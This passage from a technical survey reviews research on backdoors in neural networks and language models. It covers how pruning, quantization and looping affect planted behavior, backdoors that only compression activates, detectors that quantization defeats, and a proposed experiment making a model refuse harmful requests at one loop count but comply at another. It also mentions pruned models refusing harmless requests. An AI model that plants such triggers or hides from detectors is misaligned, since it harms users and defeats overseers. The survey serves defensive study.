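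One of the backdoors made models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. At 50 percent sparsity, removing attention heads cut its average success rate from about 21 percent to 10 percent, and removing MLP layers cut it to about 7 percent. The models still scored 43 to 45 percent on MMLU, about three quarters of their original score. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor occupies a smaller part of the network than general knowledge does.

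The difference is smaller after subtracting the 25 percent that guessing would score on MMLU. The drop from 58 to 44 percent becomes a drop from 33 to 19 points above chance, so the models kept about 58 percent of their measurable knowledge rather than 75. The backdoor kept 33 to 48 percent of its success rate. An answer counted as a success only if it carried out the harmful request, so a model that had become worse at writing would score lower even if the trigger still worked. The average success rate was only 21 percent before pruning because many of these backdoors were already weak.

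Unstructured pruning of the whole model at 50 percent sparsity reduced the same backdoor to about 2 percent. But MMLU scores fell to about 30 percent, so the models had also lost most of their general knowledge.

Another backdoor, which made the models' answers extremely negative in tone, was no easier to remove than general ability. At 50 percent sparsity, structured pruning cut the backdoor's success rate from 46 to about 26 percent, which is 57 percent of the original rate. MMLU accuracy fell from 58 to about 44 percent, so accuracy above chance shrank by almost the same proportion.

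At 90 percent sparsity, MMLU accuracy was no better than guessing, yet the measured success rate of the negative-tone backdoor rose to between 61 and 81 percent. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger. But models this badly damaged may produce text that a judge would call negative with or without the trigger. Testing the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would help distinguish the two explanations.

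### Quantization and backdoor detectors

Quantization to 8 bits can leave a backdoor intact. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted a backdoor in two image classifiers, one for everyday objects and animals and one for German traffic signs. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. They quantized both networks and ran five backdoor detectors on every version.

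| Classifier | Bits per weight | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Detectors that found the backdoor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects | 32 | 90.8 | 99.8 | 1 of 5 |
| Objects | 8 | 90.8 | 99.8 | 0 of 5 |
| Objects | 4 | 52.7 | 91.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Traffic signs | 32 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 1 of 5 |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 0 of 5 |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 1 of 5 |

At 4 bits, the object classifier lost 38 points of accuracy, while the backdoor lost only 9 points of attack success. We would expect the opposite if backdoors were fragile and separate. A likely reason is that a white square in a fixed position is much easier to recognize than a cat or a truck, so the network can still detect the square after rounding has made finer distinctions unreliable.

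Neural Cleanse was the only detector that found anything. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put every image in that class. If one class needs an unusually small patch, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. In the 32-bit object classifier, the patch for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 for all classes. In the 8-bit version, the search returned 27.9 for every class.

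Identical values for all ten classes suggest that the search had stopped working, not that the backdoor was better hidden. Neural Cleanse improves a patch by following small changes in the classifier's output. Pandey and Ye think that 8-bit weights make the output change in steps, with flat stretches that give the search no direction. Their 4-bit networks used rounded weights but did the calculations in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the detector still worked on traffic signs. Testers may be able to avoid the problem by running 8-bit weights in 32-bit arithmetic too.

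The other four detectors failed even at 32 bits, so the evidence that quantization prevents detection comes from one detector, one kind of trigger and two networks with the same architecture. Pandey and Ye used the detectors' standard settings and acknowledge that tuning might help.

Some researchers recommend running detectors before quantization. This makes sense for backdoors that already work in the full-precision model, but it misses those that appear only after compression.

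### Behavior that appears only after compression

A model can appear clean at full size and misbehave after compression. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*. After pruning or quantization, their backdoors succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in most settings. Two leading detection methods were unlikely to find the backdoors in the full-size models.

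Later work extended the result to other models and kinds of compression. Guo and colleagues studied 2:4 pruning of image classifiers, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) studied low-rank approximation. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested pruned language models. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) tested translation models that swap words such as "enemy" and "ally" after quantization. The table gives the percentage of test inputs on which the planted behavior appeared.

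| Work | Behavior | Compression | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Guo and colleagues | Wrong class for triggered images | 2:4 pruning | Under 5 | Over 95 |
| Evans and Tanner | Wrong class for triggered images | Final layer from rank 10 to 8 | 10 | 96–98 |
| Evans and Tanner | Planted answer from the language model Phi-2 | 20% pruning | 32 | 99.3 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Pruning | 2–9 | Up to 95.7 |
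| Egashira and colleagues | Refusing harmless requests | Pruning | 0.5–2 | Up to 98.7 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Inserting a brand name | Pruning | 0.1–0.9 | Up to 99.5 |
| Dardini and colleagues | Swapping friend and foe | Quantization | 0 | Up to 85 |

The 10 percent in the second row is about what a clean network would score, because one tenth of the images in that dataset belong to the attacker's class. In the language-model experiments by Egashira and colleagues and in the translation experiments, compression itself activates the behavior, which then affects ordinary requests that contain no special trigger.

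Not all of these models would pass as clean. Phi-2 already gave the planted answer to 32 percent of triggered questions before pruning, and its accuracy on normal questions then fell from 90 to 64.5 percent. The highest rates of misbehavior also depend on the compression method. The models that Egashira and colleagues tested misbehaved on 4.7 to 99.5 percent of inputs after pruning, and Dardini and colleagues found large differences between quantization methods.

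These results are possible because many different originals have the same compressed copy. In the earlier quantization example with a scale of 0.05, every weight between 0.125 and 0.175 becomes 0.15. Dardini and colleagues prove that two models that behave differently can become identical after quantization. Quantizing a model with a billion weights from 16 to 4 bits per weight discards 12 billion bits. The copy's length excludes those bits, which could encode about 10 million rules of 1,135 bits each.

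The original model and its compressed copy are therefore different functions, even if they agree on every ordinary input anyone has tried. A clean test of one does not show that the other is safe to use.

Compression can also make a model less safe when nobody has tampered with it. Egashira and colleagues pruned three ordinary language models for comparison. The models answered 3 to 8 percent of harmful requests before pruning and 22 to 29 percent after one kind of 2:4 pruning.

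Tian and colleagues recommend testing a model in the form people will use. For ordinary misbehavior, a tester can simply repeat the same safety tests after compression. If the behavior also needs an unknown trigger, testing the compressed model is no easier than testing any other model with a backdoor.

Finetuning the compressed model may help if the user knows what to look for. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a pruned model answered almost no harmful requests after five training steps on data that included examples of refusals. Finetuning on general instructions alone did not have this effect.

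### A limit below which an answer cannot change

Evans and Tanner also prove that sufficiently mild compression cannot change a classifier's answer to a given input. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights, and let $L$ be the greatest distance the list of scores can move per unit of change in the weights.

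Compression then moves the scores by at most $L\|\Delta\theta\|$. The difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance, so the classifier's answer can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\Delta\theta\|.$$

The test used an image classifier with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimate of $L$ was about 564. At 10 percent sparsity, the right-hand side of the bound was 1.61, below the margin, so the answer could not change. At 11 percent it was 5.40, above the margin, so the guarantee no longer applied. The bound was correct but very conservative, since the answer did not change until 17 percent sparsity, when the right-hand side had reached 72.87, almost 29 times the margin.

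The bound is of limited use against an unknown trigger, because it covers one input at a time and a tester can't calculate an input's margin without having the input. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the estimate of $L$, which Evans and Tanner obtained by measuring how sensitive the scores are to small changes around the current weights.

Even a perfect bound would show only that the compressed copy gives the same answer as the original. If the original has a working backdoor, mild compression is guaranteed to preserve it on every triggered input that the original answers with a large enough margin.

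### Losing rare cases while average accuracy holds

Compression can also change how a model handles unusual inputs when no attacker is involved. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied this in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, compared them with 30 unpruned ones, and counted the classes whose accuracy had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy had.

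| Compression | Overall accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.68 | – |
| 50% pruning | 75.87 | 170 |
| 70% pruning | 75.02 | 372 |
| 90% pruning | 72.60 | 637 |
| 8-bit quantization, two methods | 76.10–76.46 | 119–144 |

A shift counted as significant if it had at most a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would be counted even if compression had no effect. The counts for heavy pruning are far higher. Some classes did better than average and others worse, but the losses were larger than the gains and concentrated in fewer classes.

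At 90 percent sparsity, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' on 10 percent of the test images. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary variation between groups of networks, because even rounding the weights to 16 bits produced disagreement on about 4 percent of images.

Many of the affected images were hard or ambiguous. The unpruned networks classified only 40 percent of them correctly, compared with 77 percent of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20 percent of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of unaffected images, and that 59 percent showed several objects, compared with 40 percent. Losing accuracy on such images is less worrying than losing it on clear pictures of a rare emergency, and the overall count of affected images doesn't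 distinguish between the two.

A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), found that pruning disproportionately harms performance on features underrepresented in the data. However, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that image models can reach about 90 percent sparsity without added bias, given suitable pruning and additional finetuning.

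Language models do not always lose rare knowledge first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compares questions about popular and obscure subjects, and finds that compression usually reduces accuracy on the popular ones by a larger fraction. For example, if a model's accuracy fell from 60 to 30 percent on popular subjects and from 20 to 15 percent on obscure ones, it would lose half of its correct answers about popular subjects and a quarter of those about obscure ones, but it would still know the popular subjects better. The measured fractions depend on the model and the compression method.

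Pruning can reduce general knowledge much more than quantization does. *ACE-Compression* (2026) finds that scores on a large set of exam questions stay fairly stable under quantization, while structured pruning lowers the score of a 70-billion-weight Llama model from 67 to 45 percent. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a similar contrast in six small language models, where 4-bit quantization reduced accuracy by at most 5.6 percent and 75 percent pruning reduced it by up to 48 percent.

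Automatic tests can miss much of the damage from compression. *Saying, Not Knowing* also cites a case in which benchmarks in Japanese showed an average loss of 1.7 percent, while people who rated answers to realistic prompts found a loss of 16 percent.

These effects vary so much that a defender cannot assume compression will remove a hidden rule just because its trigger is rare. Compression may also remove a rule that a designer wants to keep for rare emergencies, even if average accuracy barely changes.

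Hooker and colleagues suggest using disagreements between compressed and uncompressed models to choose examples for people to inspect. Finding these disagreements requires no labels, so the method could also screen inputs to a model in use. If a triggered input arrived, the comparison would expose a backdoor that works in only one of the two models. It would miss a backdoor that survives compression, because both models would give the same wrong answer.

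## Networks rewritten as a looped block

Pruning and quantization leave every layer with its own weights, but rewriting a network as a loop makes several layers share one set. An exception stored in a single layer then has to fit into a block that also replaces the neighboring layers. If sharing leaves little space for exceptions, a network that converts well into a loop may contain few of them. Jacobs and colleagues converted vision transformers into loops to study how these networks compute, but they planted no backdoors.

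### Grouping the layers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole image. Every layer updates all the tokens.

Jacobs and colleagues compared the layers in pairs, measuring how closely each token pointed in the same direction after both. Neighboring layers formed a few groups with similar tokens. The block-recurrent hypothesis is that a single shared block, applied several times in a row, can do the work of each group. A network satisfies it with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every layer $\ell$,

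$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left\| f_\ell(x) - \big(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \dots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x) \right\| \le \varepsilon.$$

$f_\ell(x)$ is the original's tokens after layer $\ell$, and $B_j^{(n_j)}$ is block $j$ applied $n_j$ times. The repetition counts $n_j$ add up to $\ell$, and the average is over natural images $x$. Because the limit applies after every layer, the copy has to reproduce the original's intermediate steps as well as its output.

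An algorithm chooses the groups. It scores each possible run of neighboring layers by the average similarity within it, then finds the division with the highest total score. The main experiment used the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a popular vision model. When dividing the network into three blocks, the algorithm grouped layers 1 to 7, layers 8 to 10, and layers 11 and 12.

Layers with similar tokens might still do different calculations, so the team also swapped layers within DINOv2. Replacing a layer with another from its own group preserved accuracy, but replacing it with one from a different group made accuracy collapse.

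### Training the shared blocks

One way to train a block is to give it the original network's tokens after one layer and have it predict the tokens after the next. A three-block copy trained only this way classified 3.9 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Errors build up in use because a block receives its own slightly wrong output instead of the original's tokens.

Jacobs and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. In the first stage, each block learned its own group of layers separately, initially using some of the original's tokens and later only its own predictions. This raised accuracy to 72.7 percent, and two refinements raised it to 76.7 percent. In the second stage, they joined the blocks and trained the whole copy to reproduce all 12 layers, which raised accuracy to 82.4 percent. Adjusting the final classifier added 0.6 points.

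One of the refinements is a small network that rescales a block's calculations according to the layer the block is replacing, so the same block can behave differently on different passes. The three small networks have about 118,000 weights in total. At 16 bits per weight, that is 1.9 million bits, over 1,600 times the 1,135 bits estimated earlier for a backdoor.

The table compares the copies with the original and with DINOv2's small version. Segmentation means marking which object each part of an image belongs to, and its score measures overlap with the correct regions. A lower error is better for estimates of distance from the camera.

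| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) | Depth error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-block copy | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three-block copy | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four-block copy | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Original, 12 layers | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Small DINOv2, 12 layers | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |

The small DINOv2 has layers half as wide, so its 12 layers contain about as many weights as three full-width blocks. The three-block copy classifies photographs better than this model but does worse on segmentation and depth estimation. Those tasks depend on details of particular regions, as does recognizing a small sticker. ImageNet accuracy may therefore overstate how well the copy preserves the parts of the original that a trigger would use.

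### Program length and running time

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a network which satisfies their hypothesis is simple in a sense due to Leonid Levin. Levin complexity counts running time as well as program length:

$$K_{\text{Levin}}(f) = \min_p \left[\,|p| + \log_2 T(p)\,\right],$$

where $p$ is a program that computes $f$, $|p|$ is its length in bits and $T(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. Kolmogorov complexity omits the second term.

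The proof writes down such a program. It contains the weights of the $k$ blocks and the number of times to run each one. Running a block seven times takes about as long as running seven separate layers, so the program is no slower than the original network, up to a constant factor. If $DL(B_j)$ is the description length of block $j$ and $R(f)$ is the original's running time, this gives

$$K_{\text{Levin}}(f) \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} DL(B_j) + O(k \log \ell) + \log R(f) + O(1).$$

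The argument requires the loop to reproduce the original exactly ($\varepsilon = 0$). The measured copies all have some error, so the bound holds for them but not for DINOv2 itself.

Running time also has little influence on the total. A network that needs 50 billion operations per image adds about 36 bits for time, compared with hundreds of millions for its weights. Doubling the running time adds only one bit. The slow scheming program discussed earlier is 50 bits shorter than the honest one because it works out at run time what its designers want. It would still have the lower Levin complexity unless it took more than $2^{50}$ times as long to run, so a guarantee of low Levin complexity would not exclude it.

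### The room left in three blocks

Each block has about 7.1 million weights, so three of them take about 340 million bits at 16 bits per weight. That is a quarter of what the original's 12 layers need, and rounding the original's weights to 4 bits would save as much. 340 million bits could still hold about 300,000 rules of 1,135 bits each. The count also omits the classifier and the part that turns patches into tokens, which the copy takes unchanged from DINOv2. If a backdoor depended on weights in those parts, the copy would contain those weights too.

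The copy's errors are also large compared with a backdoor. On the 50,000 ImageNet test images, an accuracy gap of 1.5 percentage points means the original is right and the copy wrong on at least 750. Just recording which 750 takes about 5,600 bits if they follow no pattern, which is five times the backdoor budget. Given their accuracies, the two models could disagree on as many as 16,250 images if they never erred on the same one.

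Averaging the copy's error over natural images hides rare differences almost completely. If a trigger appears in one image in a million, and the copy's error on those images is 1,000 times its usual size, the average error rises by only 0.1 percent.

It is harder to predict whether the copy would inherit such a backdoor than whether an ordinary distilled student would. The training images would probably contain no trigger, which usually keeps a student from learning the backdoor. But the copy learns from the original's tokens after every layer, and these contain more information than its output probabilities. If the backdoor slightly changes the tokens of ordinary images, those changes could be enough for the copy to learn it.

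### Memorized examples and untrained networks

One experiment offers some support for the idea that exceptions make a network harder to loop. Jacobs and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and weakened a setting that normally discourages overfitting. They saved the network at several points in training and trained a looped copy of each version. The copies reproduced the original well until it began to overfit, after which their accuracy and their match to the original's class token fell.

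An overfitted network has memorized details of individual training images that don't follow any general rule, which would explain why a few shared blocks reproduce the network poorly. But overfitting also changes a network in other ways, such as the size of its weights, and this experiment followed only one network.

Memorization also makes a backdoor like this harder to detect. Storing all 50,000 training labels as separate facts would take about 332,000 bits, or 290 times the backdoor budget. Even if the network memorized only a tenth of that, one backdoor would add far fewer bits than the memorized labels, and its effect on the copy could be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between training runs.

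However, looped copies reproduced untrained networks better than trained ones. An untrained network of this size contains about 1.4 billion bits of random weights, which no lossless code can shorten much without the seed that generated them. So a network can have a good looped copy even if it has no short description. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, explain little of this result, since removing them from an untrained network made the match only slightly worse.

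A supplier could also deliberately improve the match by training with stochastic depth, which randomly skips some of the network's layers at each step. Jacobs and colleagues found that more skipping made the layers more similar and the looped copies more accurate. This method would not remove a backdoor that the training data reinforces, so an evaluator who treated easy looping as a sign of safety might just be rewarding a particular training method.

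### Models trained as loops

Some language models share weights from the start. They don't need an approximate copy, because the short description describes the model itself without loss. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two of these models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs the whole stack four times, for 192 layer applications. Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, has two opening layers, a four-layer core that repeats, and two closing layers. With 16 repetitions of the core, it applies 68 layers.

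At 16 bits per weight, Ouro-2.6B takes about 42 billion bits, or 37 million times the backdoor budget. Increasing Huginn's repetitions from 16 to 32 adds 64 layer applications but lengthens its description by only one bit.

Running the same weights for a different number of loops can change what a model does. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained small looped transformers to read a list of rearrangements of four objects and give the combined result at each position. On lists of 32 items, one group of models was right at 69 percent of positions after 8 loops, 97 percent after 16 and 78 percent after 48. The accuracy of another group, trained on a task equivalent to adding numbers on a 60-hour clock, fell from 75 percent after 8 loops to 5 percent after 48.

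Language models show instability too. In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) tracked Huginn's preferred next token from loop to loop while it solved math problems. For most tokens, the model's confidence grew steadily. For about 10 to 15 percent, it rose early and then partly reversed. Replacing unstable tokens made 53 percent of correct solutions incorrect, compared with 31 percent for stable tokens. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) examines the corresponding problem for safety training. A test at one loop count is therefore incomplete evidence if users or operators can choose another.

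### Whether a loop repeats one program

A loop with shared weights could repeat the same step, like a program, or use the same weights for different work on each pass. If every pass does the same thing, someone trying to interpret the model can understand them all by studying one.

The small models that Zhang and colleagues trained often repeated one step. Each loop extended the correct part of the answer by a constant number of positions, which depended on how many loops the model had in training. Models trained with one loop per list item advanced one position per loop, and models trained with half as many loops advanced two.

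Common tests can miss this kind of structure. Once the model's internal state stops changing, skipping a loop has no effect and successive loops look identical, whatever the earlier loops did. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 models that were all perfect on familiar list lengths but ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer lists. In all 50 that solved enough longer lists to test, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong, so the test could not distinguish models that did well on longer lists from those that did poorly. The same test could miss a hidden rule that acted in the first few loops.

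Wang and Reid examined the larger models with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a change at one layer affects a later layer, averaged over many texts. In Huginn, lenses that spanned the same distance were almost identical wherever in the loop they began, with a similarity of 0.9991 out of 1. A repeated program would produce this result, but so would a loop that had settled.

Ouro behaves differently. When Wang and Reid gave it a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, they found a representation of Italy in successive loops. The lens could carry this representation to the end of a loop but not into the next one. Each loop seems to convert its results into something close to output tokens, from which the next loop rebuilds the concept.

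This rebuilding makes Ouro difficult to correct from inside. If a defender erases a concept during one loop, later loops tend to restore it, so the defender has to erase it in all the remaining loops. One of the small models that Zhang and colleagues studied also repaired values the researchers had corrupted, while others never recovered. Editing the shared weights would affect every loop at once, but it would also affect any legitimate work those weights do.

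### Backdoors in networks with shared weights

Sharing weights does not prevent a network from learning a backdoor. The clearest evidence comes from ALBERT, a variant of BERT, a language model researchers often adapt to classify text. All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights (*ALBERT*, 2019). In *Kallima*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) compared an 11-million-weight ALBERT with a 110-million-weight BERT on three classification tasks, and the two models' clean accuracies differed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

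Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in ALBERT and BERT, using writing styles as triggers. When they rewrote movie reviews in the style of the Bible, the backdoored models gave the attacker's answer 97.8 percent of the time for ALBERT and 94.7 percent for BERT. But clean versions also gave that answer about 80 percent of the time. Rewriting a review can change its meaning or make it too unusual for the model to classify reliably.

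The increase over the clean model averages 9.0 percentage points for ALBERT and 7.5 for BERT across three datasets and four writing styles, and is larger for ALBERT in 10 of the 12 cases. These backdoors were therefore no weaker in ALBERT, which has a tenth as many weights. Even 11 million weights at 16 bits each hold 155,000 times the backdoor budget.

A backdoor in shared weights can also survive further training. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) planted backdoors in several pretrained models, including ALBERT, using meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers. Most of the triggers still worked after finetuning on Amazon reviews, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed normal.

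*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports backdoors in models that reason by feeding their internal states back through the network instead of writing out their reasoning. The attack slightly changes one input vector, and the repeated passes amplify the change until the model gives the attacker's answer. It succeeded at least 99 percent of the time and hardly affected accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Jacobs and colleagues found that the layers of DINOv2 tend to cancel small random disturbances. This does not rule out such backdoors, because an attacker can choose the disturbance and train the network to amplify it.

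### An experiment on conversion

In all of these attacks, the network already shared or reused its weights when the attacker planted the backdoor. No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in an ordinary network and then converted the network into a loop, or to have tested a planted backdoor in Huginn or Ouro.

In a fairly simple conversion experiment, researchers could plant a backdoor in a 12-layer vision transformer, convert the model with the two-stage training described above, and measure the attack success rate in the copy. They would need several other copies to interpret the result.

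| Original | Copy | Training images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 3 shared blocks | Clean | Main test |
| Backdoored | 12 separate layers | Clean | Effect of retraining without sharing |
| Backdoored | 12 separate layers, half as wide | Clean | Effect of having fewer weights |
| Backdoored | 3 shared blocks | Clean and triggered | Capacity of the loop for the backdoor |
| Clean | 3 shared blocks | Clean | Errors the trigger causes without a backdoor |

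If the copy with 12 separate layers also loses the backdoor, weight sharing isn't needed to explain the loss, which is probably due to training on clean images. If only the looped copy loses it, the cause must be weight sharing or the smaller number of weights, and the half-width copy would help tell them apart. The half-width copy would need an extra linear layer to translate between its narrower tokens and the original's. If the looped copy learns the backdoor from triggered images, the loop had enough capacity for it all along, which the ALBERT results make likely.

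Every copy should start from random weights, because a block that starts from one of the original's layers could keep old rules, as the bilingual student did after unlearning. For the same reason, the part that turns patches into tokens should come from a clean model. Researchers should repeat each condition several times, with and without the small networks that adjust a block to its current layer. They should also use at least two triggers, such as a white square that never appears in the training images and a faint pattern that slightly affects the original's output on ordinary images.

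A separate experiment would test whether a poor looped copy is a sign of exceptions in the original network. Researchers could train several networks on CIFAR-100, each with a different number of randomly chosen images relabeled at random, then make a looped copy of each. Describing 65 of these label changes to someone who already has the images takes about 1,140 bits, almost exactly the backdoor budget. If the copies get measurably worse only after thousands of changes, looping is too insensitive to reveal a backdoor of that size. The networks would need similar accuracy and the same training settings to rule out ordinary overfitting as the explanation for any difference.

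For models trained as loops, the loop count should be one of the triggers. Researchers could finetune Huginn to refuse harmful requests at 16 loops and answer them at 32. Specifying one loop count out of 32 takes only 5 bits, so this condition would barely lengthen the model's description. It would also be easy to find, because a tester can run the same safety test at every loop count the software allows.

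## Explanations scored by how much they leave to chance

A short code, a distilled student or a looped copy describes what a network does. Researchers at ARC want to explain why the network behaves that way, and they score each explanation by how much of the behavior still looks like a coincidence once the explanation is given.

### Surprise accounting

Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers who proved the theorem on detecting backdoors by a vote, described this score in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It applies to an explanation of some observed fact about a network, such as its high accuracy:

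$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. A feature of the network that had a 1 in 2 chance of arising adds 1 bit, and one that had a 1 in 1,024 chance adds 10 bits. The second term measures how improbable the observed fact remains given the explanation.

A lookup table of every output leaves nothing to chance, but the table itself is very surprising. It is a good enough explanation only if no other explanation has lower total surprise, which may be the case for facts a network has memorized.

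### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It has two halves, and each half combines all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Left to chance (bits) | Total (bits) |
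|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise of seeing them all TRUE is 256 bits. The final OR gate makes this result less surprising, because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noting the gate takes 1 bit, and $256 \log_2(4/3) = 106.25$ bits of surprise remain.

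The next explanation compares 15 pairs of corresponding wires in the two halves. In the eight pairs closest to the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75 to 78.1 percent. This saves about 15.1 bits but adds 15, so it hardly improves the total.

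The last explanation also includes the fact that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Checking the seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. This pairing and the pattern of NOT gates together mean that one half always outputs the opposite of the other. So one of them is always TRUE, and the final OR is too.

There is probably no better explanation, because Hilton chose half of the circuit at random and derived the other half from it. In general, Hilton compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the network. A random circuit of this kind has a 1 in $2^{23}$ chance of meeting all 23 conditions, so a search through about 8.4 million random circuits would probably find one.

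### From sampled inputs to all inputs

Anyone can test all 256 possible inputs of a small circuit, but the same explanation also works for circuits that are too large to test completely. For a circuit with the same structure and $n$ input bits, the explanation takes $3n - 1$ bits, or 191 bits for $n = 64$. That circuit has $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs. A billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding one particular exception, whereas the 191-bit explanation proves there are none.

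In practice, testers do not know at first that a claim holds for every input. Hilton suggests that they sample some inputs, find the best explanation for the result, then work out what else that explanation implies. Suppose samples suggest that the eight-input circuit outputs TRUE at least 99 percent of the time. This weaker fact has a surprise of about 241 bits without an explanation and a total of about 95 bits with the OR-gate explanation. The 23-bit explanation is still the best of those in the table, and it implies that the output is also TRUE on the untested inputs.

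### Minimum description length and the reference class

Given the 256 inputs and outputs of the same circuit, the minimum description length principle would replace it with a much shorter one that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. Hilton notes that minimum description length selects a model for some data, while surprise accounting takes the model as given and evaluates explanations of its behavior.

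The shorter circuit happens to be a perfect copy, but its length does not show this. We know it only from testing every input or from the 23-bit explanation.

Surprise accounting has its own unsolved problem, which is that the total depends on the reference class, the set of circuits from which the actual circuit supposedly came. The final OR gate adds only 1 bit because Hilton assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If there were four equally likely kinds of gate, the final gate and the seven pairs would add 2 bits each, and the total would be 31 bits instead of 23.

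Description length similarly depends on the choice of language, but a user can fix the language in advance. It is less clear which alternatives a trained network should be compared with. Hilton wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and acknowledged after publishing the example that the problem was unresolved. A little leftover surprise is therefore weak evidence of a hidden rule, since another reference class might remove it.

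### Proofs about a small transformer

Mathematical proofs avoid this problem because they do not assume that anything is random. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and 8,320 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the approximately 16.8 million possible inputs.

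The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. For example, 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. Gross and colleagues used this understanding to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92 |
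| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3 |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2 |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6 |

The second proof relies on a property of this architecture. Roughly, if the model is right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, it must be right on the full list. Using this property makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The property also restricts hidden rules, because a model that has it and gets even one list of four different numbers wrong must also get a simpler list wrong.

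Shortening the proof further requires approximations. The attention pattern has one main component, about 600 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise and has little effect in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where the errors from ignoring it combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up from layer to layer.

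A guarantee of 95.3 percent still leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the model could be wrong, more than enough for a backdoor. Proofs may currently be more useful for grading explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for models that matched the explanation more closely.

### Assuming independence

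The Alignment Research Center considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because a proof must account for every interaction between parts, including accidental ones. A "heuristic explanation" instead treats parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. For the transformer that finds the largest number, a heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

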